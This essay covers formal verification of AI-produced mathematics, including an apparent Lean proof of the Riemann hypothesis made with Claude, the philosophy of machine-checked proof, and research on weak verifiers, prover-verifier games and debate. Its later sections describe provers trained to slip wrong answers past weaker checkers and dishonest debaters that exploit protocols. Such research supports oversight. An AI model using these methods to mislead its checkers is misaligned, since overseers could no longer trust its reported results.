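Someone who could never have proved Fermat's Last Theorem can still notice that a formal version of it wrongly allows zeros. In that sense, a weak verifier can check whether a formal statement is the one that was meant, and the checkability standard can include this as a second check alongside the kernel's. Taylor found that a mathematician with a few hours' training in Lean can easily check a page of definitions in familiar terms.

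A reader's check that the formal statement matches the intended one is much less reliable than the kernel's check of the proof. The kernel applies fixed rules to a formal text, while a reader has to compare the text with an idea and may see what the author meant instead of what the author wrote. The risk grows with length, since one wrong symbol can change the theorem. Reading 5,600 lines at one line a minute takes 93 hours, and few people can stay attentive for that long.

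A shorter definition isn't always easier to check. Mathematicians can define a group by a *presentation*, which lists some basic moves and the rules they obey. For example, a single move with the rule that doing it four times changes nothing gives the four rotations of a square. In the discussion that Wu started, Buzzard pointed out that every sporadic group has a short presentation. But nobody can tell just by reading a short presentation of the Monster that it defines a group with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and even proving that the group is finite would be hard.

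A better way to check such a definition is to prove familiar facts about it. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and how many elements it has. The smallest, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, and group theorists know that no other simple group has that many. If Lean has checked that a group is simple and has 7,920 elements, a reader can be confident that it is M₁₁ without reading its definition.

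In the 2024 discussion, Mario Carneiro complained that "the simple group with this many elements" was a correct but unhelpful definition of a sporadic group. But it is an ideal test of another definition. If someone proved that each of the 26 groups defined in Tau Ceti fits a description of this kind, readers could check 26 short statements in Mathlib's vocabulary instead of the definitions themselves.

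This method depends on already knowing what M₁₁ should be like. If an AI system invents a new kind of object and proves a theorem about it, there may be no familiar facts to test the definition against. Readers then have only the definition and the system's own account of what it is for.

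## The Riemann hypothesis proof, accepted before anyone understood it

Number theorists have agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so its proof in November 2026 raised few doubts about definitions. The proof is a better test of the sufficiency premise, which holds that trust requires only a checker's acceptance. Torres reports that on the day of the release, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Two days later the checks had gone well, but according to Maier, nobody, including the author, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

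Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real part and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is less than about 550, with a corresponding limit for every larger number.

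### A release without a paper

Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as a four-page note and an archive of Lean code that he had made with Claude. The archive has 175,187 files, about 17.4 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The note describes some of the ideas but does not contain the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that he had chosen not to publish a draft in ordinary prose of more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the draft is about 60,000 pages. Reading 60,000 pages full time, at five minutes a page, would take about two and a half years.

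The overall plan is much shorter. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the code, divides it into three stages. The first uses a long series of constructions from number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict that limit. The third uses a symmetry of the function. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, its zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero with real part 0.4 would therefore have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second stage rules out.

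The last two stages use methods that number theorists know well, so the difficulty is in the first. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for that stage, a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn highly symmetric functions of one kind into functions of another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum, so a sum over the numbers up to a million would need on the order of a thousand.

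### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions on Xena to ask of any AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Volunteers began answering them for Alpöge's archive within hours of its release. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint certification that the archive had passed all four checks.

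The formal statement was already in Mathlib and is only two lines long. It means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. The condition that s is not 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the definitions in a journal the year before, so the statement came from people who had no part in the proof.

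Readers can also check the result without knowing anything about Mathlib's zeta function. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than 1.781 × n × log(log n). The logarithms are natural, and 1.781 is a rounded constant. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, for example, and the limit is about 39,877. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality in Lean. Anyone who doubts Mathlib's definition can read this inequality instead and deduce the hypothesis from it using Robin's theorem.

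The archive also contains proofs of four theorems about *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Alpöge calls these results the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name that often covers a broader family of functions. The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis itself. The same programs accepted all five theorems, but Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release used its own wording for the statements about L-functions.

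Two of those statements would be false without the condition that the real part of s is greater than 0. For example, one simple L-function is the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 2⁻ˢ, a factor that is zero at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points with real part 0. The proof rules out mistakes like omitting that condition, but someone has to read the statements to check that they are not too weak. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why all five theorems mean what they should.

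Compiling the code mostly required a large enough computer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without errors on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which matters because a prover who could alter Mathlib could change its definition of the zeta function. Dozens of other people compiled the archive and got the same exported proof.

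To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Sutherland listed the assumptions behind the five theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an independent audit of the archive, examines definitions that don't match their names. A bad definition can make a valid proof misleading only if the final statement depends on it, and for the Riemann hypothesis, all the definitions the statement depends on are in Mathlib. Suppose that a file deep in the archive defines "good" so that every number is good. A lemma that some number is good would then be trivial. The kernel works with definitions and ignores names, so later steps can use only that trivial fact.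 If the final theorem had needed more, its proof would have failed.

The bugs people had found over the summer made the fourth question more pressing. Some of the archive's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before the kernel receives anything, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did. That leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so it helps that several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche, which comes with its own proof of soundness. Sutherland records that the version of con-leche supplied with Lean gave no verdict, because the proof contains a kind of definition that it didn't support. A newer version accepted all five theorems in just over three minutes.

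The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel's runs on the full export were still unfinished the next morning. The discrepancy seems to matter little, since the kernel had already accepted every file individually. On November 26, it and five other kernels also accepted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems.

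Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The AI model behind the proof therefore helped to check it, and it had also written con-leche. The verdict came from the checkers, which Claude only operated. Claude's involvement would be a serious weakness if the verdict were its own opinion. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks. To produce a false verdict, Claude would have had to interfere in the same way on many people's machines, including those of anyone who checked the proof without Claude.

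### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers tried to shorten the archive by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this would have removed only about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions:

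| Edition | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable | 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact | 76,000 | 113,000 |

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. According to Jay, the rewrite takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled.

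The proof's 76,000 lines of Lean are hard to learn from, so mathematicians have been trying to write the argument in prose. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function the day after the release and a 265-page version a day later, both written with the help of several AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from an upper limit on a sum over primes, but it reduces that limit to thirteen claims that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation, dated December 2, that explicitly omits the proof of one arithmetic bound. Both accounts are incomplete in the difficult first stage.

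*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) goes much further, following Sernau's arrangement over more than 550 pages and relying only on published mathematics, without referring to the Lean code. If the text is correct, people could believe the theorem without trusting any program. But as with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper, the checkers accepted only the code, so readers have to check the prose themselves.

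Mathematicians seem eager for an explanation of the proof. On December 1, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What mathematicians want besides an answer

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that mathematicians are right not to be satisfied with Lean code. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), written about the Navier-Stokes result in September, distinguishes two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding any of them. An *intelligible* proof contains ideas that people can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct an enormously complicated valid argument without first having some of the ideas behind it. AI systems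 can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede call that an "answer" and reserve "solution" for a proof that is both.

After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede also argued that intelligibility affects why people should believe a theorem. Mathematicians value proofs because proofs give reasons for belief that don't depend on *testimony*, meaning another person's word. In principle, any reader can check a proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that proofs need to be intelligible and shareable, because otherwise people couldn't do this.

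This argument doesn't quite succeed. Someone who runs the checkers on Alpöge's code isn't taking his word for anything, even though they don't understand the proof. De Toffoli and Duede themselves had accepted in September that a Lean formalization "secures certainty". They are more convincing when they describe what else mathematicians want from a proof.

In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the geometer William Thurston described how, early in his career, he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, although plenty of good questions remained. Thurston came to believe that he had given them answers when they wanted understanding. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and that field grew. AI companies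 that release hundreds of theorems at once may repeat his mistake on a larger scale.

But Thurston's second approach had a drawback too. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained in 1993 that he had announced a great theorem about three-dimensional spaces without complete proofs, which could make it a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Other people couldn't safely build on the theorem and would get little credit for filling in the details. De Toffoli and Duede cite this case to show that an intelligible argument without a logical proof can also hold mathematicians back.

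In a 1999 paper, "Why Do We Prove Theorems?", Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could tell at once whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the machine would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent concepts and methods while they look for proofs, and they would have little reason to look if they already had the answer. He thought mathematical knowledge is mainly in the proofs, and the theorems are more like headlines.

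Unlike Rav's machine, which gives only an answer, Alpöge's archive also contains a proof. Within five days, Sernau's group had reduced it to a proof with about half a percent as much code. If Rav is right that knowledge is in proofs, those files may already contain much of it, though hardly anyone has learned it yet.

The mathematician Terence Tao treats understanding a proof as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he lists three AI-assisted results from November 20 from most to least "digested". The first, about an idealized fluid without friction, has a human-readable proof. The second strengthens OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. Its paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but the proof is not yet properly written. The Riemann hypothesis is last because its proof existed only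 in Lean. All three results have Lean formalizations, so the order does not depend on whether a machine has checked them. In an August lecture, Tao had described finding and verifying a proof as only the first stage of solving a problem, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Tao as saying in March that people prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compared the Lean code of five major proofs to see how often a step in one field relied on a step in another. The Riemann proof had the highest share of these links, at 29%. This suggests that the proof may contain the kind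 of connection Tao described, but the evidence is weak, because Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted steps into fields automatically by the names of files and results. If the proof does contain such a connection, people still have to work out which of the links matter.

### When truth is all that people need

Thomas Hales, who formalized his own proof after its referees gave up, represents a different view, that a proof should above all be reliable. Intelligibility is a poor guide to reliability, because readers may feel they understand a wrong proof as well as a correct one. Kempe's proof of the four color theorem was short and clear, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Heawood found the mistake. Several groups studied Voevodsky's faulty lemma in seminars without noticing the error.

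Many people who use a theorem also need only to know that it is true. Thousands of published results assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and on November 20 they became unconditional without anyone having to understand why the hypothesis holds. Others assume the generalized hypothesis, including one about Rabin's primality test, which checks random numbers for a witness that n is composite. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that if the generalized hypothesis is true, every odd composite n has a witness below 2(log n)². For 2047 that limit is about 116. Anyone can therefore get a conclusive answer by trying every number up to 116, and will find that 3 is a witness, so an author can no longer make 2047 look prime by testing only powers of 2.

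Knowing why the generalized hypothesis is true wouldn't make this test more reliable. But a mistake in the hypothesis's formal statement could make the test less reliable, and the communities' certification didn't cover that statement. Someone who wants to use Bach's result should care more about whether specialists have read the theorems on L-functions than about whether anyone can explain the proof.

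### Whether trusting a kernel means taking someone's word

In his 1985 article "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig argued that most expert knowledge already depends on trust. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or judged every part of it. If knowing something requires having the evidence yourself, none of the 99 knows the result. Hardwig found it more plausible that either a person can know something by having good reason to think others have the evidence, or the group knows it although no individual does. He thought experts who refused to rely on others would often be less rational, because they would replace good evidence with their own worse judgment.

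Mathematicians depend on one another in the same way. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* cites studies in which mathematicians accept much of what they know on testimony, and neither readers nor referees check every step. So the reasons that De Toffoli and Duede value, which don't rest on testimony, are often available only in principle. A number theorist who cites the classification of finite simple groups has almost certainly never gone through its proof.

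In Hardwig's example, the 99-author paper, each piece of evidence had been collected or examined by some physicist. But on November 21, there may have been no group of people who together understood the whole first stage of the Riemann proof. Hardwig's argument shows that people can reasonably believe a theorem without understanding its proof, as long as somebody else has the reasons. It does not directly cover a case in which the reasons are in a file and only programs have gone through all of them.

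Trusting those programs differs somewhat from trusting testimony, which means relying on a person's honesty as well as their competence. A kernel can have bugs, but it has no reputation to protect, and it applies the same checks however famous the author is. In this respect it is like a thermometer, and people test both by comparing independently made ones.

However, a person could apply the same rules of logic that a kernel applies. A doubter can pick any one of the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind the proof and check it by hand, whereas nobody can work out today's temperature by reasoning from the rules that thermometers obey. For someone who runs it, a kernel is therefore most like a calculator, which carries out the user's own methods faster and with fewer mistakes.

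Most mathematicians haven't run it, though. They have only read that Sutherland, Rubinstein and many others did, so Benjamin Friedman's description of trust in Lean as an appeal to authority fits their position fairly well. But they are trusting testimony that certain programs finished without finding an error, which is much easier to confirm than an expert's opinion of a long argument. To check Brian Conrad's favorable view of Masullo's 940-page draft, a skeptic had to find another expert or read the draft. Since Sernau's rewrite, anyone who doubts Sutherland can check the Riemann proof on a decent desktop computer in an afternoon.

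In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no standing in mathematics, describes submitting a paper that claimed no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for a mistake, reasoning that claimed proofs of this result almost always have one, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with the help of AI. Fukui did so and found that the last step depended on a claim the manuscript hadn't proved. The reviewer was right about the paper but had judged it by how such papers usually turn out, whereas the formalization tested Fukui's own argument.

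### Believing the theorem and knowing why it is true

People have very good reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, and they didn't have to understand the proof to get it. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes one widely amplified claim to have "debunked" the proof. Anyone who claims that Alpöge's proof fails now has to find something wrong with a short statement, an error that every checker shares, or a contradiction in the underlying logic, and other people can test any of these claims. In the dispute over the abc conjecture, by contrast, the two sides could disagree for years about whether an objection represented the argument fairly.

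The case fits the view that a checker's acceptance is a strong default better than the view that it is always sufficient on its own. This theorem had unusual advantages, since mathematicians already expected it to be true and its fame brought in dozens of volunteers to run the checks. If the checkers had accepted a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians who remembered the Collatz incident would have been wise to spend longer looking for a bug before believing it.

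Understanding why the theorem is true takes different work, and a checker can help with only part of it. Sernau's group could replace almost all of the original code and find out within hours whether the new version still proved the same theorems. People who get stuck in the Lean code can also assume that a valid argument is there to find, which readers of Mochizuki's papers never could. But no program can confirm that someone has understood the proof. The best evidence would be people using its methods on a problem that Claude hasn't already solved for them, much as Maryna Viazovska and her colleagues soon extended her sphere-packing proof. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom Torres cites, expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years.

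## When the checker is itself a weaker language model

Lean's kernel could check the Riemann hypothesis proof because every step was already written in Lean. Most AI reasoning is in ordinary prose, and people don't have time to read much of it, so AI developers already use language models to judge the work of other models. When the checker is a language model, the soundness premise can be true only as a claim about error rates, and those rates depend on the answers it is given.

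### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a prover answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 100 of them right. The verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 91% of the time. Suppose developers then train the prover to get its answers accepted. The prover gets no better at the questions, but its wrong answers become so convincing that the verifier accepts 20% of them.

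| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 91% |
| After the training | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 33% |

The verifier is the same in both rows, and someone who tested it before the training would still be quoting the 1% figure.

The prover's ability matters too. If it got 500 of the questions right and only 1% of its wrong answers passed, an accepted answer would be right 99% of the time. So we can't know how reliable this verifier's acceptance is without knowing something about the prover. That is a problem for the checkability standard, under which acceptance warrants trust whatever the source of the reasoning. A sound kernel avoids the problem because it accepts no wrong answers, however many the prover submits.

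Retries cause a similar problem, as they can with proof checkers. If the prover can't solve a problem and makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of passing, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. A verifier that rejects one will probably reject others like it, which lowers the chance of a false acceptance, but a prover that learns from each rejection may raise it.

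Asking the same verifier again helps less than another round of an interactive proof, because a model or person that misreads an argument once may well misread it the same way again. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore sets separate limits on a human checker's false acceptances and false rejections without assuming that the rounds are independent.

### A guarantee that survives retries

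*On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of verifier that a computer could learn from examples. Both read a solution one step at a time and report the first faulty step, if they find one.

A *simple verifier* has a low error rate on new solutions from the same source as its training examples. Training one doesn't take many examples. If a learning program has a million candidate verifiers to choose from and one of them is perfect, then by Balcan and colleagues' formula, about 1,840 labeled solutions are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a verifier that errs at most 1% of the time. But if the verifier flags step 5 as faulty and a prover replaces that step, the revised solution no longer comes from the original source, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

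On all but a small fraction of problems, a *trustable verifier* accepts no faulty solution, no matter how many times a prover tries. This is much closer to what the soundness premise requires.

Balcan and colleagues show how to learn such a verifier when each problem has only a few approved solutions and the learner can see all of them. The learner follows an approved solution for some number of steps, then labels every unapproved next step as wrong. Every faulty solution departs from the approved ones at some step, so a verifier that catches every departure rejects all faulty solutions, along with valid solutions that aren't on the approved list. If each problem has just one approved solution, anyone can use the verifier to find it by trying possible first steps until one passes, then doing the same for each later step. A verifier like this isn't weak in the sense used for the checkability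 standard, because it could have produced the reasoning it checks.

Most problems have many correct solutions, and a learner may see only one, picked at random. The learner can still be safe if it accepts a solution only when every candidate verifier that fits the examples accepts it. But the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the formula gives about 693 million examples for a verifier that accepts at least 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems. Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth without further assumptions.

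Learning is much easier when the candidates have a simple structure. If each candidate is a list of which of 20 axioms a solution may use, there are about a million candidates, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms, not the number of candidates. Formal logic is even easier because people can write the rules into the checker, which then has nothing to learn, but prose has no such list of permitted steps. The results also assume that one of the candidates is perfect, which is doubtful for small language models that judge prose.

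### Training the prover to be checkable

Another approach is to train the prover and the verifier together. Cem Anil and co-authors proposed this in 2021 as a *prover-verifier game* and tried it on yes-or-no questions. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI, using grade-school math problems with known answers.

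One large model plays two roles. In the *helpful* role it has to write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the *sneaky* role it has to write wrong ones that the verifier finds convincing. The verifier is a smaller model that gives each solution a score. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles, rewarding solutions that fit the role and get a high score.
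3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, reset both models to their starting points and begin the next round.

The sneaky solutions became subtler as the verifier improved. In an early one, the model was asked how many glasses of lemonade a boy had left, and it speculated about why he was selling lemonade. A later one had a single mistake, in a division. Two roommates were splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that cost $50 a gallon and covered 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to 4 gallons instead of 3 and charged each roommate $100 instead of $75.

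Kirchner and colleagues then trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. If a verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. If it had a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding for several more rounds. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover also didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes. The method therefore seems to need a verifier weaker than the prover, but not too much weaker.

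They also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. A prover trained only to get right answers began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. Contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than the untrained model's. With the helpful prover, contractors got faster and more accurate from round to round, and ended up about as accurate as on the untrained model's solutions. They also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. But that result comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

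The benefit carried over to people even though no person took part in the training, which is encouraging. However, the problems were easy, and a 45-second limit is only a rough substitute for reasoning that is too hard for the reader to follow. The attacks also came from models of the same family and had limited training, so they provide much weaker evidence of soundness than a proof that covers every prover.

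The prover also lost accuracy. The helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, while a model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for right answers got about 80%. They call the difference a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids it by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get right answers, and a *translator* learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them, without changing the answer. In the paper's experiment, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single prover trained in the older way got 22.3%.

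Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test the translations on people, so it is unclear whether people would find them easier to check. A translation also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. The translator could write a sound argument for an answer that the solver reached through a bad argument, as the chatbot did when it silently repaired a faulty factorization in Lean.

Another successor uses no learned verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method in which people write a fixed verifier and train a model to convince it that each answer is correct. The verifier must be sound against every prover, while the model's success at convincing it is measured only on average. If the model fails to convince the verifier, the user gets no answer but isn't misled. However, nobody knows how to write such a verifier for most questions.

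### When to pay for a stronger check

A fallible verifier can still help decide which answers need a better check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* studies a system with two verifiers. The weak one takes few resources to run and gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. The strong one, such as a human expert, takes more resources, and its verdict counts as correct. Under the best policy, the system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

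Suppose a wrong acceptance is as bad as running 20 expensive checks, and a wrong rejection is as bad as running 5. If a score of 0.97 means a 97% chance that the answer is right, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 of a check. That is less than running one check, so the system should accept the answer. By the same reasoning, it should accept answers that score above 0.95 and reject those that score below 0.2.

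This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that 97% of the answers that score 0.97 are right. They also need to be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1. If 10% of all answers are right, a verifier that gives every answer a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but useless. With these costs, the system would reject every answer.

Scores may not stay calibrated while a prover learns to raise them, so the paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The algorithm sends a random sample of the confident cases to the resource-intensive check. This sample reveals when wrong answers start to get high scores, which would otherwise go undetected, and the algorithm then raises the upper threshold. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the prover and holds even if the prover's answers depend on earlier verdicts, so it directly addresses the change from 1%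 to 20% in the table.

The algorithm can greatly reduce the number of stronger checks. On small sudoku puzzles, a system that sent every move to the stronger check solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest math problems, the weak verifier's scores distinguished less clearly between correct and incorrect reasoning, and the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

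But the guarantee only limits the share of wrong answers that the system accepts and the share of right answers that it rejects. In some of the experiments, both targets were 15%. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are right, those targets allow the system to accept 135 wrong answers along with 85 right ones. The proven limits are also looser than the targets. After 10,000 wrong answers, with one in ten confident cases sampled, the paper's formula still gives a limit about 10 percentage points above the target, though the measured rates settled close to the target. Both limits apply to averages, so the mistakes could be concentrated in the most important questions.

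The method also needs a more laborious check that people can rely on. In mathematics, a small model could screen proofs written in prose and send doubtful ones to be formalized in Lean. If no expert can judge an AI system's reasoning and nobody can formalize it, there is no reliable check for the doubtful cases.

### Debate, and flaws that neither side can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that a second AI system could provide the stronger check. In *debate*, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them.

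Debate can help a judge who can't check a whole argument. Suppose one debater claims that the 1,024 entries in an account book add up to $50,000, and the other disagrees. The judge doesn't have time to add them up, so the first debater must state a total for each half of the book, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to $50,000. If the overall claim is false, at least one of the two totals is false, and the opponent points to it. The first debater must then divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one entry is left, and the judge looks it up. The sum-check protocol also reduces a false total to a claim that the verifier can check, but it uses random challenges in place of an opponent. In theory, a judge limited to polynomial time could use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover under the theorem IP = PSPACE.

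The opponent in this example always knows which half is wrong, but in an *obfuscated argument* neither debater knows where the mistake is. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It splits the possible factors, up to the square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If the number is actually the product of two huge primes that nobody can find, exactly one of the 100 claims is false. An honest opponent may know that the number is composite and still have only a 1% chance of picking the false claim. For this question, the opponent could end the debate with a witness from Rabin's test, but many questions have no such shortcut.

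Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the mistake. In this example, it would give each of the 100 claims a 99% probability. Those estimates imply that one claim is probably false, so the argument doesn't support its conclusion. The prover can continue only by disputing an estimate, but it can't identify the range containing the factor any better than the opponent can.

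However, a dishonest estimator could exploit the new protocol by assigning 99% to each of 100 true claims. Each estimate is wrong by only one point, which may be too little for the prover to expose, but together they make a good argument look weak. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't affect the conclusion. A long chain in which every step has to hold is not stable, and ordinary mathematical proofs are usually such chains. Making them stable would require reorganizing them, perhaps by adding independent lines of support, and it isn't clear that this is always possible.

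### Recent debates in front of weak judges

Researchers have tested debate with judges much weaker than these theorems assume. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The strong model argued for its answer, and in some runs a critic of the same strength also said whether it agreed and why. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's score, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

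| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic helped if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three pairs where debate worked, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of such verdicts without a critic and 31% with one, which suggests that it began summarizing the critic's opinion instead of checking the answer. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

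In the successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This error rate matters most in the opening calculation. If a critic cut it from 20% to 10%, an accepted answer would be right 50% of the time, up from 33%.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference, although the theory of debate relies on several rounds to narrow the dispute. Elasky and colleagues also found some support for the idea that checking is easier than solving. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own correctly judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers.

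People may benefit more from debate than small models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 human judges on little-known scientific and technological topics. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

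| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
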